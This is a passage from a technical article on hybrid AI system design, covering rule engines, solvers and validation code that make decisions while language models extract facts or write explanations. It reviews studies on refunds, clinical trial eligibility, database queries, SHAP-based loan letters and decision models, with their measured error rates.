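It is safer to let the model reason in free text and fill in the form afterwards. In Fan's experiment, this raised Haiku's accuracy from 54.3% to 82.0% and GPT-4o-mini's from 37.4% to 56.7%. With free text alone, they scored 89.0% and 59.6%. Using a second call to fill in the form roughly doubles the number of tokens and takes longer. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by switching on constrained decoding within a single reply once the model has finished reasoning, which adds fewer than 15 tokens. With either method, the model may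 still copy its answer wrongly into the field, so it helps to limit the field to values that make sense and to have the model end its reasoning with a labeled decision that software can compare with the field.

Simple classifications need less of this. Tam and colleagues found that a strict format could improve them, and in the grading experiments by Zhang and colleagues, putting the verdict before the reasons often gave the best accuracy. Several recent closed models also lose little or nothing from a short schema. The losses range from zero to almost 60 points depending on the model and the format, so developers have to measure them on the combination they use, counting correct values and not just valid ones.

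Splitting the call won't stop a model from overriding a rule it has just written down. When the rules are explicit, it is better to ask the model only for the facts, each in its own field, and have a rule engine make the decision.

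## Keeping the decision in code and leaving the wording to the model

In this design, a language model reads the customer's message, code makes the decision, and a model turns the stored decision into an email. Suppose the owner of the sealed kettle writes, "I never opened the kettle from order 5512. Can I have my money back?"

### A refund in four steps

The model first extracts the order number (5512), the item (a kettle) and the request (a refund) from the message into fields. It doesn't fill in the purchase date, because the shop's database already has it. The schema guarantees that the order field contains a number, but not that it is the number the customer wrote.

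Code then validates the fields by checking that order 5512 exists, belongs to this customer and includes a kettle. It also looks up the purchase date. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026), a catalogue of thirteen ways to combine language models with rules, adds a check in which the model must copy the words that support each value and code searches for that quote in the source. Such checks catch many invented values, but they can miss a plausible mistake. If the customer bought two kettles and mentions both orders, the model may pick the wrong one, and that order will pass every check.

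Next, the rule engine calculates the age of the purchase and applies the shop's rules. It stores the decision together with the rule that fired and the values it used:

```
decision: deny
rule: R7
days_since_purchase: 41
limit_days: 30
```

The stored rule is the one that produced the decision, but the decision is still wrong if the purchase date is wrong or a programmer misunderstood the returns policy.

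Finally, a model receives this record and writes the email. No program reads the email back into the database, so nothing the model writes can change the decision. The email can still misstate the decision, so the shop should check the text before sending it. One program in the catalogue searches the reply for the decision word, but a search for "admitted" also succeeds on "not admitted". Handschuh and colleagues therefore advise having the model also return the decision in a separate field, which code can compare exactly. In a stricter check, a second model extracts the facts from the finished text alone, and code compares them with the record.

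The catalogue also gives five conditions that every such system should meet. The engine never runs anything a model wrote without checking it first. The system stores every model answer with its date, prompt, model and inputs. Rules make the decisions. The system accepts a statement based on evidence that code can check, such as a quote it has found, and not on the model's reported confidence. It keeps different failures distinct, so a failed call never looks like a "no".

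The last condition is easy to break by accident. Assembled, a customer-support software company, warns users that a workflow step's true-or-false value can contradict its reasoning. It advises them to separate the two, to compare dates and identifiers in code, and not to let a refund depend on a single true-or-false value from an AI step. Its sample code returns "true" if two dates match and "false" if they differ, if one is missing, or if one is in the wrong format. The next step therefore receives the same value for a real mismatch and a failed extraction, and a customer could lose a refund because the model wrote "March 3" instead of "2026-03-03". Returning a third value, such as "unknown", for missing or wrongly formatted dates would prevent this.

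The American tax program TurboTax divides the work the same way for millions of people. According to its maker, Intuit, a tax engine calculates the return and Anthropic's Claude explains the result, such as why a customer has a balance due or didn't qualify for a child tax credit. Anthropic's *Intuit helps millions of customers confidently file taxes with federal tax explainers* reports that customers rated these explanations as more helpful than earlier ones written without Claude. Intuit mentions real-time accuracy checks and tests on thousands of examples, but neither company gives an error rate. Because most customers can't check a tax explanation themselves, their ratings are evidence only that it is plausible.

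Some of the questions also need more than a stored decision. When a user asks why a refund is lower than last year's, the engine can supply the numbers for both years, but someone still has to choose which differences to mention. If the model chooses, it decides part of the explanation's content as well as its wording.

### Values that never pass through the model

A model can change data even when it only has to present it. Hoang measured this in *Structured Hallucination in Tool-Using Agents*, using an AI travel agent that shows flights. The model received a finished list of flights and a fixed instruction to present it, for 50 queries in each of four conditions. In three conditions, the model wrote out the list as Markdown, as JSON or under a schema that the service enforced. In each of these, 87% to 89% of the field values were intact on average. The errors included wrong times, shortened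 names and missing rows. In the fourth condition, the server sent the search results straight to the user's screen, alongside the model's text, and all of the values were intact.

That 100% is true by construction. The score compares the values on the screen with the values from the search tool, and in the fourth condition code copies the tool's values to the screen. Only a bug in that code could lower the score. The result therefore doesn't measure how good the model is or whether the search found the right flights.

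*Fidelity Collapses with Table Size, Not Turn Count* (Hoang, 2026) followed this up with 24 whole conversations, in which the model also had to interpret requests such as "only afternoon departures". In one version, the model received the full list and rewrote it after every request. In the other, the model only chose the settings of a filter, code applied the filter to the stored list, and the result went directly to the screen. The filter version got 92.3% of 339 replies completely right, and the rewriting version 45.7%. A single wrong value made a reply count as wrong. With partial credit, the scores were 98.2% and 82.7%.

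The errors that remained in the second version came mainly from the model misinterpreting requests. If the model sets the filter to the wrong hours, the customer sees the wrong selection of flights, although the flights are real and the prices are correct because those values bypass the model.

The length of the list mattered a great deal. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had to rewrite the list itself, it got 83% of replies right with 5 flights and 6% with 100. Stronger models coped with longer lists. GPT-4o-mini failed with fewer than 10 flights, while Gemini 2.5 Pro held up until about 200. Current models may do better still, though they would also be slower and more expensive than a filter. (Hoang works for the company that makes the travel agent.)

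Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) applies the same idea to records that combine copied values with judgments. The system turns the log of an industrial shift into a structured summary for the next crew. In the first prototype, a model wrote the whole summary. Every output was valid JSON, but none had content in every required section. The developers then went through the output fields and found that the log already contained the values for more than half of them, such as times and severity levels.

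The new version works in four passes:

1. Code copies the known values from the log.
2. The model answers only the questions that need interpretation, such as which section an entry belongs in, and labels each answer with the entry's identifier.
3. Code merges these answers with the copied values. If the model has also returned a value for a copied field, the code keeps the original and logs the conflict.
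4. The model links the conclusions in the summary to the log entries that support them. Microsoft describes this pass as the least tested.

An identifier that the model invents can't add a made-up event to the summary, because it has no entry in the log. Omissions are harder to rule out. The sample merge code goes through the identifiers that the model assigned to each section, so an entry the model left out would be missing from the summary unless other code counts the entries.

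In tests on 15 artificial logs, the share of complete summaries rose from 0% to 47% with the new design. The incomplete summaries all covered shifts in which the operator had logged no system conditions. The developers then made the software state what it had examined and that it had found nothing, which raised the share to 73% and later to 100%. Without that statement, the next crew would not know whether an empty section meant a quiet shift or a software fault. A summary counted as complete if every section was present and filled, so the 100% doesn't show that the model put the entries in the right sections.

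A developer can protect the values in an email in a similar way. In a pattern that Handschuh and colleagues call "Model Selects, Rules Write", the model is told that the sentence is about an application fee, but not how much the fee is. It writes the words before and after the amount, and code inserts the amount. The code also rejects any wording that contains a digit, to stop the model from adding its own number, but an amount written in words, such as "two hundred francs", would get through. Handschuh and colleagues have no measurements of their own for this pattern, but they cite a hackathon entry that wrote civil-protection alerts. The official warning term and all the facts survived word for word in 99% of 120 alerts when code built the slots, and in 45% when the same model translated freely.

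### VERDICT: a solver that matches patients to trials

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) extends the design to deciding whether a patient meets a clinical trial's criteria. The criteria can contain alternatives and exceptions, and patient records often leave out facts needed to check them. The paper's system, VERDICT, therefore uses a solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once.

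A language model first translates the trial's criteria into a formula made up of small conditions, such as a minimum age or a diagnosis. It then looks for each condition in the patient's record. If the record settles the matter, VERDICT marks the value as observed and keeps the supporting text. If the record is silent, a written policy may supply a value, which VERDICT marks as imputed. Otherwise the condition stays unresolved. The solver then applies one test:

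eligible = (the trial's criteria AND the observed and imputed values) can all be true

Suppose a trial requires patients to be at least 18, with stage IV cancer and normal kidney function. A patient is 54 and has stage III cancer, and the record contains no kidney test. The patient is ineligible whatever the kidney result would be, and the solver's trace shows how it derived this. The solver also searches for the smallest change to the known values that would reverse the decision, here changing the cancer stage from III to IV. The paper calls such values pivotal conditions and lists normal kidney function separately as an assumption.

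Because the solver may choose any value for an unresolved condition, "eligible" means only that nothing known rules the patient out. In one of the paper's examples, a 65-year-old man has symptoms of a blood clot in the lung. VERDICT confirms that he is old enough and that the exclusions for pregnancy don't apply, leaves twelve other items for the screening visit, and records "eligible". This is reasonable for a first screening, but anyone who reads only that field could take it to mean much more.

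In the last step, a language model, the verbalizer, puts the result into words. In simplified form, the paper defines this step as

VERBALIZE(criteria, patient values, d, trace, assumptions, pivotal conditions) = (d, text)

The decision d appears on both sides because the software passes it through unchanged. The text isn't protected in this way, and in one example it lists a stable medication history both as confirmed and as still to be checked.

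The researchers compared VERDICT with systems in which a language model makes the decision itself, using 552 patient-trial pairs from the SIGIR collection and 363 from the TREC collection. The table gives F1 scores.

| Collection and language model | VERDICT | Best system without a solver |
|---|---|---|
| SIGIR, GPT-4.1 | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| SIGIR, GPT-4o | 0.836 | 0.806 |
| SIGIR, GPT-4o-mini | 0.754 | 0.691 |
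| TREC, GPT-5-mini | 0.828 | 0.776 |
| TREC, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.704 |
| TREC, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.738 | 0.663 |

VERDICT came first every time, but its lead in the first row is small. The paper's percentages imply that VERDICT alone was right on 45 of those pairs and its rival alone was right on 32, a difference that could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.17). The SIGIR labels also came from GPT-5, using five differently worded prompts, not from doctors. Using a solver doesn't guarantee good results. Another system, in which a model writes new solver code for each case, scored between 0.470 and 0.700 on TREC.

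The stronger case for VERDICT is consistency. The researchers measured how often decisions by GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini matched a policy for handling missing information. They matched in 63% to 70% of cases without the policy in the prompt and 65% to 68% with it. Even when the models received verified facts and software had selected the right policy for each missing value, the figure was only 71% to 81%. Li and colleagues similarly found that models often failed to apply the rules even when they had the facts. The solver applies the policy the same way every time, provided the earlier steps have classified the conditions correctly.

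The researchers also tested whether the stated reasons for a rejection were the real ones. One model edited the patient's record to remove those reasons, a second model checked the edit, and the original system then decided again. If the reasons were real, the patient should now have been eligible. Among the systems without a solver, the best changed its decision in 65.0% of cases and the worst in 26.6%. A clinician judged about 80% of a sample of the edits to be valid, so bad edits may explain some of the unchanged decisions.

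For VERDICT, the corresponding figure is 100% by construction, because the solver defines a pivotal condition as one whose change reverses the decision. This is mathematically certain for the formula, but if a model has to reread an edited patient record, it may miss the change and the decision may stay the same.

A clinician who did not know which system had written each explanation preferred VERDICT's in 24 of 32 comparisons, with five ties. This is encouraging, but it is one person's opinion of a small sample, and it mainly measures how useful and convincing the explanations seem.

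### Checking every field the model returns

QueryProof, which Lee (2026) presents in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, gives the model even less authority. The system answers business questions from a database, but it uses a small model (7 billion parameters) only to match a phrase to one of the company's defined measures and to write the database query. Code rechecks every field of the model's replies. For example, if the model outputs a claim that the database has no information on a subject, the code searches the database and discards the claim if it is false.

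QueryProof uses rules to decide whether to answer, ask for clarification, decline or refuse. If a company defines two kinds of revenue and a user asks only about "revenue", the rules make QueryProof ask which one. Lee also tried letting the model choose. This spared users a few unnecessary clarifying questions but caused four times as many wrong guesses when the user's question was ambiguous.

QueryProof responded correctly to 43 of 80 test questions, compared with 24 for a 32-billion-parameter model prompted directly. QueryProof answered 37 of the questions. Of these, 24 were answerable, and it got them all right, although with so few cases the true error rate for such answers could still be as high as 12%. It should have declined the other 13 or asked for clarification. It also declined 12 questions that it could have answered and asked for needless clarification on 4.

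On the 32 ordinary questions, both systems were right half the time. QueryProof's whole advantage came from the difficult questions, such as those the database couldn't answer. The larger model had none of the company's definitions or checks, so the test doesn't show that rules are better than a larger model with the same information. Lee also found five phrases from the test questions in QueryProof's phrase list and removed them before the test, but some knowledge of the questions may still have influenced the design. The size of the advantage is uncertain because many of the questions were variations on the same few templates.

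The last of QueryProof's checks examines the query's result, for example to see whether the query applied the right period. In a trial, the checks rejected none of 140 correct queries. They were much worse at catching errors. In one set of development questions, 14 of the 86 answers that passed were wrong (16%), and in another, 8 of 24 were wrong (33%). The checks rely on the same definitions as the rest of the system, so a mistake in a definition can get past all of them.

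### Wrong facts upstream

The more facts a decision depends on, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong, as with the claims in an email. A typical trial in the TREC collection has nine criteria, and in an audit, VERDICT translated 94.3% of criteria completely correctly. If the errors were independent, about 41% of trials with nine criteria would contain at least one translation error.

Yet when the researchers traced VERDICT's 59 wrong decisions on TREC with GPT-5-mini, they attributed only 10 to mistranslation, or 2.8% of all 363 decisions. Many translation errors evidently did not change the decision, for instance because the patient also failed another criterion. They can still affect the explanation, which may cite a mistranslated criterion as a reason.

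In the largest group, 31 of the 59, VERDICT had translated the criteria correctly but treated facts missing from the record differently than the people who made the benchmark did. A better model wouldn't necessarily fix this, because somebody has to decide what the system should assume when a fact is missing.

Stricter validation doesn't always help. When Handschuh and colleagues required an open model with 8 billion parameters to support every value with an exact quote, accuracy fell to 45%, compared with 60% for the model alone, because the check rejected correct values when the model misquoted the text supporting them. Extraction can be worthwhile with a model that quotes reliably. Handschuh and colleagues also had a model answer ten questions about 100 agreements, including six that asked for complete lists. Working alone at a low effort setting, the model got none of the six lists exactly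 right. When the model only extracted the facts, and rules compiled the lists from them, all ten answers were correct. The extraction cost 43.6 cents, while the model alone cost 1.2 cents per question, so extraction would take at least 36 questions to pay off on cost alone.

### Cases without a rule

Suppose the customer asks for a refund after 41 days because they spent the past month in the hospital, and the shop has no rule for this. An engine that denies every request it doesn't recognize would refuse the refund and store the refusal like any other. It is better for the engine to return "not covered" and pass the case on.

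In the pattern called "Division by Competence", the model assesses a case when the rules give no result, and a person makes the decision with the assessment as a note. The model's own confidence doesn't affect whether a case is handed over. Handschuh and colleagues have only a demonstration of this pattern, so it's not known how many cases a real system would hand over. That number largely determines whether the design saves the shop any work.

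When one kind of error is much worse than the other, a developer can combine several checks and act on the strictest result. A bank might hold a payment if its rules flag it, if a model finds the payment's description suspicious, or if the model fails to answer. This suits payments because a delay does far less harm than a fraud. It suits refunds less well because every added check brings its own false alarms, and each false alarm could cost an honest customer money.

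### The cost of rules

Someone has to write the rules, test them and change them whenever the policy changes. A model can help draft them. In five trials by Handschuh and colleagues, a model was asked to turn the sentence "A claim above 500 francs needs a receipt" into a formal rule. The final rule passed six hidden test cases in every trial, though in two trials it needed one correction first. A person still has to approve the rule, because test cases catch only the mistakes someone has thought of.

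Putting rules in code may not be worthwhile when there are few of them. Handschuh and colleagues simulated intake interviews of 4 to 96 questions. With up to 48 questions, a reasoning model that applied the rules from its prompt made the right decision in at least 58 of 60 interviews, about as often as a system in which code applied them. The model was right in 39 of 60 interviews with 64 questions and 31 of 60 with 96. The system with coded rules was right in all 770 of its runs. On a simple review of five documents, the model alone was right 12 times out of 12 and cost less than half as much as the system with coded rules. The interviews were artificial, and the researchers developed the rule engine themselves, so the point at which coded rules become worthwhile will differ elsewhere.

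Coded rules can also make errors easier to find. In a simulation of telephone triage, a model alone was right in 274 of 280 runs, while a system that combined coded rules with a model was right in only 243. The stored verdicts and reasons showed that all of the combined system's errors came from a fault in how a model judged the callers' answers. After a correction in one place, the combined system was right in 278 of 280 runs, and in 199 of 200 with new callers.

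### Judgments that no rule can settle

Some decisions depend on a judgment that nobody can reduce to a rule. Suppose the shop refunds defects but not ordinary wear, and a customer sends a photo of a scratched kettle. The developers can write "if the damage is wear, deny", but someone still has to decide whether the scratch is wear. If a model looks at the photo and fills in `damage: wear`, the rule engine will apply the rule and store the rule's number, but the record won't show that the model in effect made the decision.

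The shop should therefore store each value with its source, as VERDICT does when it separates observed from imputed facts. The record would then show that the purchase date came from the order database and that `damage: wear` came from a model's reading of a photo. An employee could look at the photo before the shop refuses the refund, and the email could invite the customer to dispute the finding about the scratch.

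## How accurately a model describes a decision it did not make

A refund email may need only one reason, but a loan decision often depends on many factors with different weights. A lender might use a predictor, a statistical program trained on past loans, to estimate the chance that an applicant will default, and have code refuse the loan if the estimate is too high. A language model that then writes the refusal letter can't change the decision, but it can give the applicant the wrong reasons, even when the right ones are in its prompt.

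### A loan decision in three numbers

Researchers usually test this by giving a language model a prediction with its table of attributions and asking for a short narrative. Most use SHAP, which starts from a baseline, the predictor's average estimate, and divides the rest of the estimate among the features:

estimate = baseline + sum of the attributions

A hypothetical lender uses a predictor with only three features. The baseline is a 30% chance of default, and the lender refuses anyone at 40% or above.

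| Feature | Applicant's value | Attribution | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan term | 48 months | +20 points | 1 |
| Savings | $200 | +8 points | 2 |
| Credit history | no missed payments | −5 points | 3 |

The estimate is 30 + 20 + 8 − 5 = 53%, so the lender refuses the loan. SHAP gets the 20 points for the loan term by comparing the estimates with and without this applicant's term for every combination of the other two features (neither, savings only, credit history only, both). It then takes a weighted average of the four differences.

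Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, score a narrative in two steps. A second language model extracts the value, direction and rank that the narrative gives for each feature, and code compares them with the table. Each of the three gets its own score:

accuracy = correct statements / features for which the narrative makes such a statement

Suppose the letter gives the applicant's savings of $200 as the main reason, followed by the 48-month term, and adds that their credit history counted against them. Both stated values and two of the three directions are right. Only one of the three ranks is right, because swapping two features counts as two errors.

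The extraction step seems to work well. It flagged all 60 narratives that a model had written from scrambled tables, and wrongly flagged only one of 53 correct narratives written by people. Seven of the 60 narratives people wrote contained an error or were too vague to score. People's accuracy on direction was about 97%, similar to that of the four language models tested.

### Direction is the hard part

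In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) used four public datasets on German borrowers, Saudi employees, Portuguese students and American law school applicants. From each dataset, they took 100 people who had received an adverse decision, such as a refused loan, because of a predictor's estimate. They gave five language models each person's profile, the three features with the largest attributions, and an explanation of what positive and negative attributions mean. The models then wrote a narrative of up to 250 words for each person.

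| Model | Value | Direction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

These figures count features, not whole letters. For Claude, up to about 4% of the narratives may contain a reversed direction. For GPT-4o mini, the share is somewhere between 29% and 86%, depending on how the errors cluster. (The two GPT models date from 2024 and 2025, so a lender using a current model should expect fewer errors.)

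Even the small models got most values right, so copying the table is evidently not the main difficulty. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, asked three models only for a ranked list of the features in a loan decision. The models almost always returned the right set of top features when the prompt included the attributions, but their lists had little in common with the attributions when it didn't. A language model therefore needs the table, but may still describe it incorrectly in prose.

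In 86% of the direction errors Van den Bulck and colleagues found, the model presented a favorable feature as a reason for the adverse decision. The two small models did this with more than half of the favorable features, and Claude did it with 3%. The researchers call such statements plausible falsehoods and identified two mechanisms behind them by reading the narratives.

Models sometimes get the direction of a factor's effect wrong because they rely on prior assumptions instead of the table. Having one to five years of work experience counted in favor of every Saudi employee who had it, but GPT-4o mini said it counted against them in 37 of 39 cases, reasoning that longer experience goes with stability and commitment. Among the German borrowers, having no checking account and having a credit history labeled "critical" both counted in the applicant's favor. GPT-4o mini never described such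 values correctly, while Claude and GPT-4.1 did so 80% to 94% of the time.

A model can also misrepresent the facts to justify the decision. For a third of the students, all three features in the prompt pointed toward passing. Ministral and Mistral Large described some of these features as risks, telling students who had never failed a class that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". GPT-4o mini even changed the facts, telling employees who had received outside job offers that they had received few.

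The student cases were misleading partly because of the study's design. SHAP measures how each feature moves an estimate away from the average, but the decision depended on a limit, which was a 10% chance of failing. A student with a below-average risk could therefore still be placed in remedial classes. The honest explanation was that the school intervenes at a low level of risk. The prompt included the limit and the student's estimate, but it also told the model to explain which features were most important in driving the prediction.

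### Where the finding comes from

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues came across the first mechanism in 2024 while testing their scores on false tables. They reversed the order of the features and the direction of each feature's effect, so that a table might imply that scoring five goals had hurt a football team's chance of an award. The models' narratives matched the original directions between 15% and 31% of the time, depending on the model. That figure would have been at most about 4% if the models had followed the false tables as closely as the real ones. In the student data, the models most often restored the original direction for the number of classes a student had failed, where the false direction was especially hard to justify.

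The researchers had falsified the table, so these corrections happened to describe the predictor accurately. But the models had no way to detect the falsification, and they also change surprising entries when the table is accurate. Those are the entries an applicant most needs to hear about, because nobody would guess them.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) describes a loan case in which almost everything went wrong. A 34-year-old tenant with an income of $92,000 asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the predictor estimated a 94% chance of default. The written explanation was generated by phi-2, a 2023 Microsoft model with only 2.7 billion parameters.

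| Feature | Attribution | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.330 | not mentioned |
| Renting | +0.118 | raises the risk |
| Business venture | −0.072 | raises the risk |
| Income | −0.057 | raises the risk |
| Age | −0.009 | raises the risk |

Three of the four statements that could be checked were the opposite of what the evidence showed. The narrative also left out that the loan was as large as a year's income, the one feature that obviously explains the result.

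Pratama and Tseng blame the model's prior beliefs, including that a high income is good. But that belief agrees with the attribution, so it can't explain why the model counted the income against the applicant. The second mechanism fits better. The prompt labeled the applicant high risk, and the model presented whatever it mentioned as a reason for that label. The error about age is different, because the prompt's four attributions did not include age, so the model had no stated direction to reverse. As Pratama and Tseng point out, a single worked case can't give a failure rate. It does show that restricting a prompt to computed attributions doesn't guarantee a narrative that agrees with them.

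### Who gets the wrong reasons

A model can treat everyone alike and still be wrong more often about some groups. In the Saudi data, 53% of the women and 26% of the men had one to five years of experience. GPT-4o mini nearly always gave the wrong direction for this feature, so it gave 37% of the women and 70% of the men the right direction for the most important feature.

Van den Bulck and colleagues tested whether the label mattered by changing it and leaving the rest of the profile alone. For young employees, who also tended to have little experience, the model was right 34% of the time with the true age and 32% with an older one. The errors came from the low experience rather than the stated age, so deleting such labels from the prompt is not a reliable fix. With GPT-4o mini, removing sex and age led the model to misstate more values for women and young employees.

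Mistral Large was less accurate about students in poor health (83% of directions right, against 92% for other students), even when the prompt left out their health. More of these students had three favorable features in the prompt and an adverse decision for the model to explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant differences between groups, mainly because they made few errors. Most groups had about 50 people, so the study could have missed small differences.

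### Checking the text and sending it back

The scoring method can also be used to correct narratives. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) had a model extract the claims from a narrative, used code to compare them with the table, and gave the errors to a model to rewrite the narrative. They started with 100 narratives, deliberately using the worst of four batches. By Claude Sonnet 4.5's count, 30 of them contained an error. That number fell to 6 after one rewrite by Claude and to 3 after a second.

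He and Martens repeated this with four other models and two more elaborate versions. The table shows how many narratives still had an error after two rewrites.

| Model | Told which statements were wrong | Also told how to correct them | With a reviewer for style as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 9 | 28 |
| GPT-5 | 6 | 9 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 14 | 5 | 21 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 21 | 8 | 47 |
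| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 13 | 28 |

The weaker models needed explicit corrections. The style reviewer, another copy of the same model, undid much of the improvement. Its suggestions included grouping related features, which disrupted their order of importance, and sometimes reversing a direction because the true one sounded odd. A company that runs its letters through a final edit for tone should therefore check the facts after that edit.

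Each model extracted the claims from its own rewrites, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Many of the remaining errors were false alarms, in which the narrative was arguably right but the model misread a phrase such as "slightly improved". He and Martens did not check for wrong narratives that passed. Their formula also counts a missing value as correct, so a model could avoid an error by replacing a wrong number with "many".

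In *A Two-Stage LLM Framework for Accessible and Verified XAI Explanations*, Mermigkis, Metaxakis and colleagues (2026) use a second model to judge each explanation as a whole. Without this check, three open models with 14 to 30 billion parameters made errors in 22%, 33% and 41% of their explanations. Qwen3 had the highest error rate as a writer but was the best judge, correctly classifying 95.2% of the explanations from the model with the lowest error rate. Based on its published scores, Qwen3 accepted about 27 of that model's 209 faulty explanations, so roughly 4% of the explanations it accepted still had an error, down from 22% before the check. DeepSeek-R1 was a poor judge because it tended to accept wrong explanations.

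Pratama and Tseng propose checking whether every feature a letter names was in the prompt, whether each direction matches, and whether the letter names the most important feature. If a letter fails, they recommend sending a fixed template instead. They say the checks need no further calls to a model, which seems optimistic, because something has to extract the directions from free text before code can compare them.

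### Fixed sentences

With a template, a person writes the sentence and code fills in the slots, as in "Your loan term of 48 months raised your estimated risk more than any other factor." The value, direction and rank then match the table unless the code has a bug. The letters tend to be stiff, and someone has to write wording for every case.

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, by Feustel, Rach and colleagues, nine experts and eleven lay readers rated pairs of answers to users' questions about loan decisions and diabetes risk. One answer in each pair came from a template and the other from an OpenAI model. The table gives the average ratings for factual correctness on a scale from 1 to 5.

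| Answers | Experts, template | Experts, model | Lay readers, template | Lay readers, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 pairs | 4.54 | 3.82 | 3.59 | 3.79 |
| The 5 pairs about SHAP | 4.55 | 2.35 | 3.91 | 3.29 |

The experts rated the model's answers clearly less factual than the templates. Lay readers rated the model's answers more factual overall, but that difference could easily be chance (p = 0.42), and for the answers about SHAP they too rated the templates higher. Both groups found the model's answers more coherent, plausible and useful.

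These ratings are opinions, not counts of errors, and within each group the raters agreed on factual correctness hardly more than they would by chance. The score for SHAP was also low because the system's chart had a reversed axis, on which positive bars meant good news. The model was told about this but sometimes went back to the usual reading, whereas the templates had been written for that chart.

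### What the checks miss

A narrative can get every value, direction and rank right and still leave something out, because the scores cover only what it mentions. A letter to the invented applicant that omits the credit history would score 100% while concealing the one factor in their favor. *NEURON* (2026), a system for explaining clinical predictions, measures omissions by the share of the attributions' total size that belongs to the features mentioned. The letter would get

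(20 + 8) / (20 + 8 + 5) ≈ 85%

and *NEURON*'s own narratives averaged 94%. But a model can't mention what it never receives. In Pratama and Tseng's system, the four features in the prompt accounted for only 72% of the total on average.

Emphasis is harder to score. In 38% of its letters to non-white law school applicants and 12% of those to white applicants, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added a sentence saying that race and gender had played no part in the decision. When Van den Bulck and colleagues changed the stated race of the non-white applicants to white, the share fell to 10%. The sentence is true, but it takes up part of the letter's 250 words. Letters to non-white applicants mentioned 15% of the features outside the top three when the prompt stated their race, and 28% when it didn't. GPT-4.1 wrote less positively about boys than about girls, and less positively about the same girls when the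 researchers labeled them as boys. Removing race and gender from the prompt eliminated most of these differences.

Narratives also tend to include reasons that can't be checked against the table. One of Claude's letters, which scored 100% on all three measures, told a borrower that a low checking balance signals a limited financial cushion. The predictor has no concept of a cushion, and the attribution is only a number. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call such statements assumptions and tried to catch unreasonable ones by measuring how improbable they are according to a language model. This worked for 42 of 47 assumptions that the researchers had distorted by hand, but not reliably for assumptions that models wrote to justify false tables.

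All these checks depend on the table being correct, and it may not be. Pratama and Tseng also computed attributions with LIME, another common method, which fits a simple model to the predictions for slightly altered versions of a case. LIME and SHAP shared eight of their ten most important features, but the feature LIME ranked first was eleventh under SHAP. Pratama and Tseng also write that attributing a decision to a feature is not the same as attributing it to a cause. In the same system, a record of past default ranked sixteenth of seventeen features under SHAP, while the lender's own loan grade, which they say already reflects past defaults, ranked second. A letter based on the table would leave out the defaults even though they had influenced the decision through the grade.

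*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared attributions with the effects of directly changing 116 features inside a language model. SHAP's importance ranking correlated at only 0.26 to 0.28 with the measured effects, and its directions showed no significant correlation. Features inside a language model are very different from the columns of a loan application, so these numbers don't apply to lending, but they are a reason to test attributions before basing letters to applicants on them.

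The distinction matters most when a letter includes advice. The 20 points for the loan term are an average over combinations of features, so the applicant can't use them to predict the result of asking for 18 months instead. The lender can find out by running the predictor again with the shorter term, and should do so before recommending that term in the letter.

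## Models that return a decision and no text

Some products avoid wrong explanations by using a decision model, which reads a case and a question and returns one of the allowed answers with probabilities, but writes no text. TypeSafe AI introduced this class of model with Jev on September 15, 2026. Developers released open versions within weeks, and *System1-Arena* (2026) lists similar products from Microsoft and OpenAI. *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models* (Rafe and Das, 2026) cites an analysis of 2,170 public software projects that call Jev, for example to filter content or choose an agent's next action.

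### One request

Snowflake, a data company, announced its own decision model with an example. Shortened, the request is:

```
state: (text of a support ticket)
question: Which team should handle this?
options: billing, technical, sales
```

and the model returns:

```
choice: billing
probabilities: billing 0.954, technical 0.029, sales 0.017
confidence: 0.931
```

This is a Choice question, which in Jev can have up to 255 options. A Score question places the case on a scale of described levels. In the same example, the model rates the customer's frustration from 0 (calm) to 2 (very angry) and gives the three levels probabilities of 0.015, 0.180 and 0.806. The score is the weighted average:

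0 × 0.015 + 1 × 0.180 + 2 × 0.806 ≈ 1.79

A yes-or-no question, which TypeSafe calls a Noul, returns only the probability of "yes", here 0.88 that the message is urgent.

The confidence value adds no information, because software calculates it from the probabilities. The 0.931 is (K × p − 1) / (K − 1), where K is the number of options and p is the highest probability. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for Jev. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) reports that several open models use another formula, which would turn the same three probabilities into a confidence of 0.80. If a developer sends every decision with a confidence below 0.9 to a person, switching to one of those models would send this ticket to review, even if the probabilities stayed the same.

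### Calibration

Probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the answers are right. Of all the answers a model gives with a probability of 80%, about 80% should be correct. To measure this, researchers group answers by their stated probability, compare each group's average probability with its accuracy, and average the differences, weighted by group size. The result is the expected calibration error. Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 90%, of which 90 are right, and 100 answers at 60%, of which 50 are right. Its error is

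0.5 × |0.90 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.50| = 0.05

A calibrated model can still be useless. If a shop refuses four requests in five, a model that gives "deny" a probability of 80% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help predict which requests the shop will refuse.

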